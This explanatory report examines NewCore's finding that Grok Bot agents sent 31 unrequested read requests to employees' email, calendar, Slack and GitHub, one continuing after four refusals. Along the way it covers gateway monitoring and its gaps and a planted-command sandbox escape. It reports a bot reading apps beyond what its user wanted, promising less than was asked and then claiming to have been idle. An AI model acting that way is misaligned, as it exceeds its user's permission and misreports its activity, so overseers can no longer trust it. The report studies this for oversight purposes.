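# Grok Bot's requests to a user's work accounts after it was told to stop (NewCore, November 2026)

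## How Grok Bot comes to act without being asked

Grok Bot is an AI agent for office work. Its developer, xAI, also makes the Grok chatbot and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. xAI's 2026 announcements use the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. The company launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026 and released version 1.0 on 2 November. Grok Bot is always on, meaning it keeps running, and can start work, while its user is away.

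In November 2026 NewCore, a security company that sells software for supervising AI agents, reported that two employees' bots had made 31 requests for data in work accounts such as email, calendar, Slack and GitHub. Neither employee had asked their bot to do this, and one bot continued after its user told it to stop acting on its own initiative. NewCore's software held all the requests until they expired. The company attributed the behaviour to how xAI designed the product, not to a software flaw.

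### A bot with its own computer

An ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages, but much of Grok Bot's setup stays in place after it answers. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (2026), a user's guide by the blogger Flavio Copes, describes the central part of that setup as a persistent Linux machine in the cloud, one for each user. A user can create several bots, each with its own job, conversation and memory, and they all work on that one machine. Each bot has a separate screen, but they share files, browser cookies and logged-in sessions. Creating a second bot therefore does not keep it out of accounts that the first has signed into.

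The laptop or phone is only a way of reaching this machine. When the user's laptop is closed or turned off, the files stay on the machine, the browser stays logged in, and scheduled tasks still run.

The other half of the product is its connected apps, the services that a user has authorised the bot to use under the user's identity. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, described connecting X by picking it from a catalogue and signing in on an ordinary login page, with no code to edit or keys to paste. A plugin (xAI's word for a connector) then gives the bot named operations in the app and returns structured data. Where no plugin exists, the bot can open the website in the browser on its cloud machine. This breadth separates Grok Bot from coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which, as InfoQ (2026) noted, centre on software development in a terminal. The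 important change for IT departments, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, is that an agent that signs into business systems may inherit its user's access to customer records, email and internal tools.

The August beta of Grok Bot was open to subscribers of three plans. Ten days later xAI added more plans and a limited trial for everyone else, and in early September it opened the bot to large companies, with controls over access, networks and auditing, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026). By 8 November, Parvez (2026) was calling the choice of subscriptions a "jumble" in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*. Several of the plans belong to Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX was buying at the time. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data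 Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor was developing Grok Bot before the launch. This probably explains why a company's administrator finds the bot's settings in Cursor's dashboard.

### One turn, step by step

Grok Bot does everything in turns. A turn is one cycle in which the model reads its context, decides what to do and calls tools. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), which relays NewCore's findings, describes these cycles as central to the issue.

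Suppose a user asks which of tomorrow's meetings still lack an agenda. The platform first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the new message, earlier conversation, whatever the bot has stored in memory about the user and the job, and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as listing tomorrow's calendar entries. If the model makes this call, the platform sends it to the calendar service with the credential that the user created at login. The service confirms that the credential is valid and returns the entries. The platform adds them to the context, and the model may call another tool, such as one that opens the notes attached to each meeting, before it writes its answer and the turn ends.

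The user authorizes Grok Bot once, at login, and the credential stays valid afterwards. Every later request is made in the user's name, but the credential doesn't record whether the user wanted it. This matters for the NewCore episode because the calendar service can't distinguish a request made to answer the user's question from one that nobody asked for.

The cycle also does not need a question to start. If the platform assembles the same context but puts a timer signal where the user's message would have been, the model still reads it, produces an output, and can call the calendar.

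Some tool calls are checked before they run. Ubergizmo reports that the bot asks permission before it writes data or changes anything in an app, and xAI has a model-based check, Auto Review, that either lets an action run or sends it to the user for approval first. Reading is less restricted, and users tend to set up the bot that way themselves. The sample instructions in *A deep dive into Grok Bot* let the bot read connected systems and prepare drafts, but require approval for publishing, sending email or buying anything. This division is sensible for preventing damage, but it does much less for users who worry that the bot is looking through their mail at night, since a read request changes nothing in the app that they would later notice.

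### Three ways for a turn to start

The simplest way for Grok Bot to start work is for a user to send it a message. One message can start a job that runs for hours. If a user asks for a spreadsheet at six and the bot is still filling it in at midnight, the bot is working unattended, but on a task the user gave it.

A routine is a recurring task that runs on a schedule or in response to an event. McAteer, for example, set up a bot that checks for new customer-support tickets every fifteen minutes. A user can also have a bot follow along during a piece of work, then save the steps as a routine and repeat them. Each run happens without a new request, but the user set up the routine and can edit its schedule, delete it or inspect its full run history in the desktop app.

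The third way a turn can start is a background check-in, which the platform's servers begin without anyone sending a message or scheduling anything. The cloud machine sleeps when idle (a phone call to the bot wakes it, according to Copes's guide), and xAI's documentation and changelog mention automatic check-ins and background wakes. According to Ubergizmo, check-ins do not appear in the chat window or chat history. When NewCore reported the matter to xAI on 4 November, users could not turn check-ins off, even by deleting every routine. A setting to do so appeared eight days later.

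Bots can also set one another to work by sending messages, but any such chain still begins with a user's message, a routine or a check-in.

The phrase "keeps working while you are away" covers all three cases without distinguishing them. For a job begun by message, it means that the bot finishes what it was given. For a routine, it means that the bot runs on a timetable. For a check-in, it means that the platform starts the model to see whether there is anything to do. A user who has met the phrase in the first sense has no particular reason to expect check-ins.

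### xAI's case for bots that take the initiative

xAI did not hide the fact that its bots would act unprompted. It sold them on it. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the August launch post, presents "always-on agents" that finish jobs and return only when something needs approval. Further down, under a heading about trusting bots with more over time, it promises that they will follow up on conversations the user dropped, nudge a colleague's stalled handoff and grow more proactive, "picking up work before you need to ask". The employees quoted in the post describe letting go as the reward. One, in sales, trusts a routine to run forever and values not having to verify or review it. Another used to check on the bots every fifteen minutes, until the bots asked why there were so many questions.

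SpaceXAI explained the reasoning behind the interface in September, in *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). The essay observes that most AI products revolve around a session that the user opens, watches and closes. The designers wanted an agent that outlasts the session and "can carry responsibility on its own", and the essay's subtitle lists "work that starts without a prompt" among the results. They replaced the list of past chats with a roster of bots, each showing its latest news: an inbox down to three messages, a missing taxi receipt, a customer who seems to be wavering and a check-in already drafted. The essay also raises the question of when an agent's work should become visible, which applies to the unrecorded check-ins that NewCore described.

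SpaceXSI went further when it announced version 1.0 on 2 November. The subtitle of *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertises bots that "take on work without being asked". In the milder body text, the bots recognise work that needs doing and "offer to take it on", anticipate what a team will need next, and bring people in when a decision calls for judgment. The difference matters because an offer gives the user a chance to refuse.

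There is a real argument behind the marketing, which is that an assistant that waits for instructions cannot help with an unanswered email nobody thinks to ask about. But the bot has to read the mailbox to notice that email, and it has to read Slack to recognise work that needs doing there. Even when the bot only offers to help, it sends the request to read before the user can turn down the offer.

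### What xAI told users about background access

The announcements promised that Grok Bot would act without being asked, which requires data. NewCore complains that xAI never clearly explained this connection to the people whose accounts were at stake.

According to Ubergizmo, the bot shows a short message during onboarding stating that it keeps working while the user is away and that it interacts with connected apps. The message soon scrolls off the screen, and the user does not have to agree to anything. NewCore found that the message did not explain that the system starts background turns without a prompt from the user and uses the connected apps during those turns. The documentation and the changelog briefly mentioned automatic check-ins and background wakes, but not that these reach into connected apps.

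A careful reader of the onboarding message, the changelog and the launch post could have worked out that a proactive bot with access to a mailbox would look in it, which makes the charge against xAI narrower than outright concealment. This is still a weak defence, because few people piece together a product's behaviour from three documents. The launch post also offers a more innocent reading of the onboarding message. It explains the cloud computer by saying that "jobs do not stall when you step away", which suggests that the bot carries on with jobs it already has. xAI did not respond to requests for comment, Ubergizmo reports.

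### How a gateway catches a request

A check-in that leaves nothing in the chat is hard for a user to discover. NewCore could see the requests because its own software sat between the bots and the apps. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), a machine-written French summary of Ars Technica's report, describes the company's product as a managed gateway between AI agents and the tools and accounts they can reach.

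A tool call can go directly from the agent's platform to the app, or it can go to a gateway first. The gateway logs which agent sent the call, whose account it concerns, the requested action or data, and when it arrived. It can then pass the call on, refuse it, or hold it and alert the account's owner. In NewCore's arrangement, a held request expires without reaching the app unless the owner approves it within three minutes.

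Silence therefore counts as a refusal. This default matters for an always-on agent because someone asleep at three in the morning will not see an alert within three minutes. If requests went through unless somebody objected, the bot would have the most freedom to act during the hours when it was least supervised.

A gateway's log also doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, because the gateway records each call when it arrives. But the log covers only traffic that passes through the gateway. It would miss a bot that reached the same mailbox by opening a webmail page in the browser on its cloud machine, using a login already stored there. NewCore also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the kind of product that caught the requests. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, but not much reason to doubt that a logged request took place.

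A log entry records the time, account and operation, but not the event that started the turn. To tell whether a request came from a message, a routine or a check-in, someone has to compare its time with what the user had typed and scheduled.

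## What happened: four refusals, a promise and new requests the next morning

The two bots in NewCore's report belonged to NewCore employees. They sent their 31 requests over five days, according to *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com. Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, raised the alarm, and the company published the findings on Tuesday 17 November 2026.

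### Requests at night and with the laptop closed

Le Fil IA reports that some of the requests came late at night while the employee slept, and some while the employee's laptop was shut. The bots could still send requests then because they run in the cloud, although both French accounts describe them as installed on the employees' computers.

Because the lid was closed, the employee can't have been typing to the bot on that laptop at the time. They could still have messaged it from a phone, because Grok Bot has had an iOS app since its first day. The night-time requests are better evidence that no message had just arrived, though this depends on the employee's word about being asleep. Neither fact rules out a routine, or a long job that someone started earlier. To rule those out, NewCore relies on the two employees' statements that they had asked for nothing of the kind.

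All 31 were read requests, and nobody approved any of them. NewCore's gateway held each one until it expired, so the bots received no data from them. Developpez.com wrongly reports in its headline that the bots accessed the employees' data, although the summary beneath it correctly describes 31 requests. Le Fil IA makes the more careful claim that without the gateway the attempts would have succeeded and the employees would not have known. This is very likely true, given how freely Grok Bot can read connected apps.

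The count of 31 requests is a poor guide to how much an unsupervised bot would read. A model can call several tools in one turn, so a single background check-in might try the calendar, the mailbox, Slack and GitHub. At four requests each, eight check-ins would be enough to reach 31. The gateway may also have changed the count by blocking the requests. A model may retry a request that expires, which would raise the count. But blocking may also have lowered it, because a model that received a list of emails might have gone on to open several of them, and these bots never received a list.

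### The bot that was told to stop

Only one of the two employees is reported to have had the four exchanges that made the episode notable. Some summaries are unclear about this. Le Fil IA, for example, first says that both bots carried on after being told to stop, but its details concern only one employee and one bot. The other bot's requests are evidence of what Grok Bot does when nobody has asked it for anything, but weaker evidence about whether it obeys instructions.

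The employee refused the bot's initiative four times. The bot replied that it would not set "it" up and would stop suggesting recurring check-ins. The next morning, about 15 hours later, it was sending requests again. When asked afterwards about its activity, it said it had been idle.

The morning request came 15 hours after the bot's answer, so the bot had answered the previous afternoon or evening. After a gap that long, the request is unlikely to have been left over from a turn already under way when the employee wrote, as one that arrived within a minute or two could have been. The gap is also far too long for a mismatch between the chat and gateway clocks to have put the events in the wrong order.

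קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet, names email and calendars as the bot's targets after the refusals. The French accounts add Slack and GitHub, but they list the apps for both bots together, so this bot may not have tried all four after its promise.

### Four orders, or four declined offers?

The press accounts disagree about what the employee refused. In Le Fil IA's version, the employee ordered the bot four times to stop doing anything on its own initiative, which would mean the bot disregarded a clear and general order. In the other version, the bot offered four times to take on recurring work, and the employee declined each time. In that case, the employee had refused specific proposals, and the bot then did something it had not proposed.

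The version in which the user ordered the bot to stop is less well sourced. Le Fil IA's article is a machine-written French summary of an English report by the technology site Ars Technica, and the site states that no human read the text before publication. A summariser could easily turn "declined" into "ordered it to stop". Ubergizmo also writes that the bot ignores commands to stop, but in a general description of the product that doesn't recount the four exchanges. The ynet report says users "refused", which fits either version.

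At least the last of the four exchanges almost certainly began with an offer from the bot. The best evidence is the bot's own answer, which Le Fil IA reproduces in translation. The bot promised not to set something up and to stop suggesting recurring check-ins, which makes sense only if it had been suggesting them.

The employee may still have ordered the bot to stop, because people often turn down an offer in broader terms than the offer itself. An employee asked for the fourth time whether the bot should check something every morning may well reply that it should do nothing unless asked. One account could fairly describe that message as declining an offer, and another as an order to stop. Most likely, the bot made offers and the employee declined them, at least once in words that went beyond the offer. The exact words of the four refusals would settle the question, but Le Fil IA gives only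 the bot's side of the exchange.

In both versions, the employee repeats the refusal. If the bot was making offers, three refusals in a row failed to stop even the offers, which the employee could see in the chat. If the employee was giving orders, something must have prompted the second, third and fourth.

### When the five days were

NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support team on Wednesday 4 November. The bot later claimed to have been idle during the night from Thursday to Friday, presumably in answer to a question from the employee about that night. The last such night before the report was 29 to 30 October. If the five days were consecutive and included that night, they fell between 25 October and 3 November.

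Late October is the best estimate, because a security company that finds an agent trying to read its employees' mail has little reason to wait weeks before telling the developer. An earlier week is possible, since the beta had been running since August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | xAI launches Grok Bot in beta |
| Probably late October | Two bots send 31 requests in five days; one employee refuses four times |
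| 2 November | xAI releases version 1.0 |
| 4 November | NewCore reports the behaviour to Grok Bot support |
| 12 November | xAI adds the proactive messages setting |
| 17 November | NewCore publishes its findings |

If this dating is right, most or all of the requests came from the beta. That does little to excuse xAI, because version 1.0 was already out when NewCore wrote to support, and it also had no way to turn off check-ins. Refusing in the chat was the obvious thing for the employee to try.

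### How far to trust NewCore's evidence

NewCore's central claim is that a bot kept making requests after its user had refused. The requests appear only in the gateway log and the refusals only in the chat, so the claim depends on both records. The log is stronger evidence for an outsider because it shows whether a request reached the gateway. The meaning of the chat depends on its wording, which press accounts report differently.

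xAI indirectly confirmed part of the story when it added a setting that lets a team's administrator stop background check-ins. A company does not add a switch for something its product doesn't do. But the existence of check-ins does not establish that they reach into email or Slack, and for this NewCore's log is the main evidence.

Two bots are enough to show that the behaviour can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it depends on the bot's work, the apps its user has connected or the software version. Both bots belonged to one company, whose employees probably use AI agents in similar ways. NewCore argues that the behaviour follows from the product's design, which predicts that other users' bots should behave similarly, but two bots are a small test of that prediction.

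NewCore sells the remedy, so it had an incentive to present the requests in the most alarming light. It also chose which bots and which days to write about, and these may not be typical. The same log entry can come from a bot that looks at a calendar at 2 a.m. to prepare for a morning meeting or from one that searches a mailbox for no reason.

Nobody has yet published a replication of NewCore's findings. The ynet report groups them with two other Israeli studies of xAI products from the same month, but those studies concern different problems. The security company Profero found that one malicious command, planted where a Grok Bot would read it, could break out of the bot's isolated workspace and give an attacker control of the server, and then of connected services such as email and calendars. That flaw needs an attacker, whereas NewCore's bots acted without outside interference. The company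 Claroc studied Grok Build, a tool for making small web apps. It found 37,571 live apps and could open 35,578 of them without a password. A sharing default combined with easily found web addresses exposed them, rather than an agent acting on its own initiative.

A company could easily repeat NewCore's observation by routing a few bots' connected apps through any supplier's gateway, giving some bots no work, telling others to stop, and comparing the logs after a week. The proactive messages setting was still on by default when Ubergizmo reported on it on 23 November, so a new bot should show the behaviour if NewCore is right about the cause.

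## What the user asked for and what the bot agreed to

In its answer to the fourth refusal, the bot agreed to less than the employee seems to have asked for. It promised not to set up recurring checks and not to suggest them, but it didn't promise to stop waking without a prompt or reading connected apps. The answer still sounds like agreement, and Le Fil IA takes it that way, describing an agent that confirmed an instruction while violating it.

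### The instruction and the reply, phrase by phrase

In its broadest reported form, the instruction was for the bot to stop all action on its own initiative. "All action" includes reading, because searching a mailbox is an action even if it leaves the mailbox unchanged. "On its own initiative" limits the order to work the bot starts itself, so an employee who gave the order could still ask the bot to find an email, or keep a routine they had set up themselves. The order has no end date, so it holds until the employee withdraws it.

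The bot said that it would not *set up* what was on offer and that it would stop *suggesting* recurring checks. Le Fil IA gives this reply in French, translated from Ars Technica's report, so the finer details of the wording are not very reliable, but those two verbs probably are.

Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, part of the product's official documentation, tells users to create a routine by asking the bot in chat and to confirm details such as the schedule, time zone, data source and what needs approval. Users do none of this for a background check-in. The first promise is therefore about a routine, and the word "it" limits the promise to the routine the bot had just offered.

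The second promise covers only what the bot writes in the chat. The bot could keep it and still try the mailbox every hour. Keeping it may leave the user worse informed, because the offers were the only sign of the bot's initiative that the user could see. Once they stop, it can look as if the bot has obeyed.

The word "recurring" narrows the second promise further, since a single look at tomorrow's calendar is not recurring. "Check-ins" is also confusing, because xAI's documentation uses it for turns that start in the background, while the bot apparently meant scheduled tasks it had offered to take on. An employee who reads that the bot will stop suggesting recurring check-ins could easily conclude that it will stop checking in.

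### Five behaviours under each reading

On a broad reading, the employee told the bot to do nothing they hadn't asked for. On a narrow reading, the employee turned down a recurring check each time the bot offered one. The table shows how both readings, and the bot's reply, apply to five things Grok Bot can do.

| Behaviour | Does the broad reading bar it? | Does the narrow reading bar it? | Does the bot's reply bar it? | Did it then happen? |
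|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a routine | Yes, unless the employee asks for one | Yes, for the routine on offer | Yes, for the routine on offer | No report of it |
| Offering a routine | Yes | No, though four refusals discourage it | Yes, for recurring checks | No report of it after the promise |
| Starting a turn unprompted | Yes | No | No | Almost certainly, by the next morning |
| Reading an app | Yes, unless the employee asks | No | No | Attempted, but the gateway held every request |
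| Changing something in an app | Yes, unless the employee asks | No | No | No sign of it: NewCore recorded only read requests |

The bot's reply closely follows the narrow interpretation of the request, except that it gives up future offers as well as the current one. It differs from the broad interpretation on unprompted turns and on reading or changing apps. The bot's permission requests still protected the employee against unwanted changes, but there was no similar safeguard for reading.

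As far as anyone has reported, the bot kept both of its promises. No press account mentions a new routine or a new offer after the fourth refusal, which weakens the charge that the bot broke its word. The more serious charge is that the bot did what its user had told it not to do. Whether it did depends on how broadly one should read the refusals.

### The case for a narrow reading

Declining an offer does not normally forbid everything related to it. If a colleague offers to write a weekly summary of the team's calendar and is told "no, thanks", they know that nobody wants the summary, but they may still look at the calendar.

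The employee's situation partly supports this reading. They had connected their accounts to a bot that xAI advertised as taking the initiative, so some initiative was the default, and declining one proposal didn't change that. A user might also decline a recurring check for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as finding another message every morning a nuisance or not wanting routines to use up the plan's allowance. For that user, a bot that checks the calendar quietly and sends a message only when two meetings clash might be ideal.

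A bot can also read refusals too broadly. If it took every "no" as a general ban, it would stop doing useful things its user had never objected to, and the user would have to grant permission again for each of them. People would soon find this tiresome and might give the bot sweeping permissions just to make it work.

### The case for a broad reading

On the other side, the employee refused four times, which is good evidence that they meant it. It is weaker evidence of how broadly they meant it, because a person who hears the same offer four times will say no four times. If the employee was instead giving orders, the repetition is stronger evidence, since people rarely repeat an order they believe the other party is following.

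A better argument starts from why the user refused. Routines are the most controllable kind of unattended work Grok Bot does, and background check-ins are the least. A user who turns down a scheduled look at their mailbox has hardly agreed to an unscheduled one they can't see. The exception is a user who only wanted fewer messages, but the bot couldn't know that was the case without asking.

xAI also weakens the narrow reading by the way it presents the product. In its launch post, SpaceXAI invited users to message bots "like a colleague" and said that the bots learn how their users like things done. SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate*, a help page last updated on 12 November, likewise compares using the bot to messaging a teammate and advises users to keep requests natural. People who write naturally leave a good deal unsaid and rely on the other person to fill it in. A company that encourages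 its customers to write this way can't then hold them to the letter of what they wrote.

The broad reading of the refusals is better, mainly because getting it wrong does less harm. The user would miss a reminder they could get back with one message, whereas a bot that reads the refusals too narrowly goes through private correspondence against the user's wishes, and the user may never find out. When the bot can't tell which reading is right, it can ask in one sentence whether the user also wants it to stay out of their apps between requests. In this case, the employee was already in the chat and could have been asked.

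### What Grice's account adds

*Logic and Conversation*, a lecture by the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975, is the classic account of how people mean more than they say. Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature.

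In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the passer-by has only said where a garage is. The driver assumes the remark is meant to help and, since a closed garage would be no help, concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open.

The employee's refusals work in a similar way. The employee may have said only that they did not want a certain check, but a listener who considers why they refused it so firmly will probably conclude that the employee does not want the bot looking through their accounts unasked.

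Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The passer-by could add that the garage might be shut. The employee could have written that the bot shouldn't set up the check but could read their mail at any time. That wouldn't be contradictory, so a plain refusal of the offer at most implied a ban on reading. It would still surprise most readers, which suggests that they had already inferred the ban. If the employee did order the bot to stop all action on its own initiative, the literal meaning of that order covers reading.

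Grice's account also applies to the bot's reply, where it supports two readings. Suppose someone asks a flatmate to clean the kitchen and the flatmate says "I'll do the dishes". The person who asked will probably infer that the floor will stay dirty, because a flatmate who meant to do everything would have said so. By the same logic, a bot that promises only to stop suggesting checks has hinted that it will go on with the rest.

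But the person who asked can draw that inference only because they know that a kitchen has a floor. The employee had little reason to know that background check-ins existed, let alone that they could access connected apps. Someone who knows only about the offers will take a promise to end them as complete agreement. The employee therefore had almost no way to notice what the bot's reply left out, though a reader who knew how Grok Bot works could have seen it. This is true whether or not the model had anything like an intention to mislead.

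### Developer norms on the scope of an agent's work

So far the question has been whether the refusals forbade the bot to read. A developer can also ask whether anyone had permitted it to.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The September 2025 version requires an agent that works autonomously to stay within a scope that it and its user both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (including access to data) are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent may widen the scope only with explicit approval, and its autonomous activity must end unless a person renews it. The Model Spec also tells models to consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intent behind it.

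Under a rule like this, the dispute about how to read the refusals matters much less. Even on the narrowest reading, an employee who declines an offer has not approved anything, so the bot would need permission from somewhere else to look in the mailbox.

xAI could answer that it had one. OpenAI allows a trusted application to set the scope in advance, and the Grok Bot user had connected the apps and seen the onboarding message. The difficulty for xAI is that both sides have to understand the scope. Because the message left out background turns, a user could accept everything in it and still not know what they had accepted.

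OpenAI's document does not bind xAI, and xAI does not appear to have published a comparable norm for how Grok Bot should interpret the scope of an instruction. SpaceXAI instead advises users to state explicitly "what the Bot may change, and where it must stop for you". The sample prompts set limits of this kind. In Cursor's *use cases*, the prompt for a chief-of-staff bot has it review the user's channels, inbox, calendar and meeting notes, but forbids sending messages or changing meetings. A prompt for reviewing customer accounts rules out contacting customers and editing the sales database. These limits are sensible for tasks that require reading, but a user who models their own on them will restrict changes, and all of the requests in NewCore's log were for reading.

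The help page's passage on bots that message each other comes closer to the employee's problem. SpaceXAI says that no switch prevents these messages, that bots follow their users' instructions about them, and that if a bot keeps starting new work, the user should open its chat and ask it to stop. Users therefore have good reason to expect that a refusal in the chat will work. Yet Ubergizmo reports that users cannot halt background check-ins through chat prompts. These statements can both be true, since a message from another bot and a signal from xAI's servers are different triggers, but a user can't be expected to know which of them activated the bot.

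xAI does apply something like OpenAI's renewal rule to routines. After a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep their routines running and pause them if it gets no answer, according to Cursor. The same principle would suit background check-ins, which the user never set up in the first place.

### How to word a stop instruction

A good stop instruction covers four things: the action, the trigger, the apps and the duration.

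The instruction should name reading among the actions it forbids, using plain verbs such as open, search and list. A model may take "Don't do anything" to mean "don't change anything", particularly in a product whose own examples distinguish between reading and making changes. The instruction should also separate doing from offering, because the bot in NewCore's report stopped only the offers.

The trigger is the event that is allowed to start work. "Stop taking the initiative" is unclear when xAI's servers start a turn, because people can disagree about whose initiative it was. It is safer to list the permitted triggers and exclude all others. For most people, the list needs only messages from the user and routines the user asked for. The instruction should also mention messages from other bots, which can wake a bot too.

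The user should write "any connected app" and then give examples, because a list of only four services might seem to allow the use of a fifth. The instruction should also mention the browser on the bot's cloud computer, which is another way into the same accounts.

The duration matters because xAI distinguishes current work from lasting rules. SpaceXAI recommends the message "Stop now" to end work immediately, but that doesn't prevent a turn from starting the next morning. For a lasting rule, Cursor suggests opening with a phrase such as "From now on" and asking the bot to remember the rule. Cursor says a bot's memory holds preferences, facts and summaries of its work. A summary can easily reduce a broad rule to "user doesn't want recurring check-ins", so it is worth asking the bot to store the rule word for word.

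It also helps to send the rule as a new message, because a reply attached to the bot's offer looks like an answer to that offer. SpaceXAI recommends threads for feedback on a single result. A thumbs-down is even worse than a reply, and the company warns users not to rely on a reaction alone for a decision that affects safety.

In the NewCore case, the employee could have answered the fourth offer like this:

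> No, and here is a general rule. From now on, start work only when I send you a message asking for it, or when a routine I asked for is due. A message from another bot doesn't count. At all other times, don't open, search, list or change anything in any connected app, including my email, calendar, Slack and GitHub, and don't reach them through the browser either. Don't offer to do these things. The rule lasts until I tell you in this chat that it has ended. Save it word for word. Then tell me what you will stop doing, and what may still happen when I haven't written to you.

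The last sentence is a request for the bot to restate the rule, which is more useful than asking whether it has understood, because a model can answer "understood" to anything. A model can also repeat the user's words without showing much about how it would apply them, so asking what may still happen is the part most likely to reveal a gap. A test case also works well for this. The employee could ask whether the bot may look at the calendar at seven the next morning if nobody has written to it and no routine is due, and the only acceptable answer is no.

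### How to spot a reply that promises less

If the bot had answered this longer message with the same two promises it actually gave, the employee could have compared them with the rule part by part. The bot would have promised not to set up or suggest a check, but it would not have promised not to run one. It would not have specified a trigger, an app or a duration. "It" refers to a single proposal, while the rule covers everything, and "recurring" leaves room for one-off checks.

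The easiest warning signs to notice in a bot's reply are verbs about talking, such as suggesting, offering, mentioning, reminding and notifying. They describe what the user will see, and a bot can stop doing all of them without changing what it does in the background. Words such as "proactively" or "regularly" are also worth checking, since each adds a condition that the user did not set.

The employee's next message should then point out that the bot has agreed not to suggest checks, and ask whether it will also stay out of every connected app until it gets a message or a routine comes due. That question is harder to answer with another partial promise than a fifth "no" would be.

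In a satisfactory reply, the bot would say that, until the user lifts the restriction, it will not open, search or change anything in a connected app unless the user has written to it or one of their routines is due. If the platform can still wake it at other times, the bot should say so and add that it will end those turns without calling any tools. This would still be only a promise, and the bot may not know enough about its platform to make it accurately. But if the bot had admitted that something else could start its turns, the employee would have known to look for a control outside the chat.

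## Why the requests continued

Explaining the requests on the morning after the bot's promise requires knowing what started the bot and why it then tried to read the employee's apps. Four explanations are worth testing. The model may have interpreted the refusals too narrowly. The text it received that morning may not have included the refusals. xAI's servers may have been starting check-ins on a schedule that the chat could not change. Or the model may have had a clear instruction and acted against it.

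More than one of these explanations can be true, because a schedule can start the bot and the model's output can then determine what the bot does next. The table names each explanation and lists the evidence that would distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | The morning turn's context contains the refusals, and an explicit ban on reading stops the requests | Requests continue after an explicit ban on reading |
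| Lost instruction | The context lacks the refusals, or holds only a weaker summary of them | The context contains the refusals in full |
| Server schedule | Turns start at times unrelated to the chat, as often after a refusal as before it | Check-ins stop or become rarer after a refusal |
| Disregard | The context contains a clear ban, and the model calls the apps anyway | The ban is missing or ambiguous |

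Most of these tests depend on the context of the morning turn. A gateway does not record that context, so anyone outside xAI has to rely on indirect evidence.

### What started the turns

NewCore traced the calls to turns that began on the platform's servers. This is strong evidence that a server schedule woke Grok Bot, and it fits the fact that the laptop was closed and the employee was asleep.

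A model can change something outside the conversation only by calling a tool that the developer has provided. Cursor's *Settings and notifications* describes one such change, in which a desktop user turns off a bot's notifications by asking the bot. Background check-ins had no switch at the time. If the model also had no tool for stopping them, it could only write that it would stop, and the server's timer would keep running. A user who had already turned off notifications by asking would naturally expect check-ins to work the same way.

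xAI's documentation would not have helped the employee find the cause. Where it explains what happens to approvals while the user is away, it gives routines, triggers and messages from other bots as examples of work that starts without the user. If someone responded to a surprising request by deleting the routines, removing the triggers and stopping messages from other bots, the check-ins would still continue.

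A server schedule would explain why the model was running, but not why it requested email. Once woken, the model could have ended its turn without calling any tools.

The schedule could answer both questions if the servers started the requests instead of the model. Cursor says that the login tokens for connected apps stay on its connector backend and that a bot uses tools without receiving the tokens. A developer could therefore program the servers to fetch the day's meetings and unread mail before each check-in and pass the results to the model. The model would then not decide whether to read the accounts, so telling it to stop would not prevent the requests. Nothing published so far shows that Grok Bot works this way, but NewCore's log might. A fixed program would send the same calls in the same order at every check-in, while a model's calls would vary with the bot's job and recent conversations.

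The number of check-ins would also help show whether the requests were the model's choice or automatic fetching. If the servers woke both bots every hour, there were 240 check-ins in the five days, and the 31 requests came from at most 31 of them, or 13%. Most check-ins would then have involved no request to an app, which looks like a choice by the model. Automatic fetching would be much more plausible if there were only about eight check-ins. The press accounts give only the total number of requests.

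### Grok Build's uploads

In July 2026, a user of Grok Build, xAI's tool for building software, told it not to open certain files, but it uploaded them anyway. The software around the model uploaded the files regardless of whether the model decided to open anything.

An instruction typed to a coding agent influences only the model, not the code that copies a project folder to a server. That code can still upload the files even when the model follows the instruction exactly.

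Grok Bot's check-ins resemble the Grok Build case because instructions in the chat don't affect the timer either. But Grok Build's software itself did what the user had objected to, whereas a timer only starts a turn. Unless the platform fetches data automatically, the model still had to call an app before anyone's email was at risk. The comparison therefore explains why messages to the bot could not stop the timer from starting new turns, but it explains the requests much less well.

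### A refusal read too narrowly

The bot's reply is the best evidence for a narrow reading. The bot wrote its limited promise right after the fourth refusal, when the employee's message must have been in its context, so forgetting can't explain why it agreed to less than the employee seems to have wanted.

The repeated offers may be further evidence that the model treated each "no" as the answer to a single proposal. If all four came within one conversation, the model probably had the earlier refusals in its context each time. If they came days apart, forgetting would explain them equally well. The dates of the four exchanges would help to decide this, and the employee can presumably still find them in the chat.

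A narrow reading of the user's refusals could easily have led to the next morning's requests. When the check-in signal arrived, the model would have found the refusals in its context and concluded that the user wanted no recurring check and no more offers. It would then have looked for something useful to do and asked for the day's meetings and the unread mail, planning to write to the user only if something was urgent. Under this reading, the requests were consistent with what the bot had told the user. SpaceXAI promised in its launch post that its bots would pick up work before their users ask, and if xAI's hidden instructions to the model use similar language, they make this reading more likely.

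The explanation is much more plausible if the employee declined the bot's offers than if they ordered it to stop acting on its own initiative. A capable model would be unlikely to interpret that order as permission to search a mailbox. It is also unclear whether the model that wrote the promise was the same one running the next morning.

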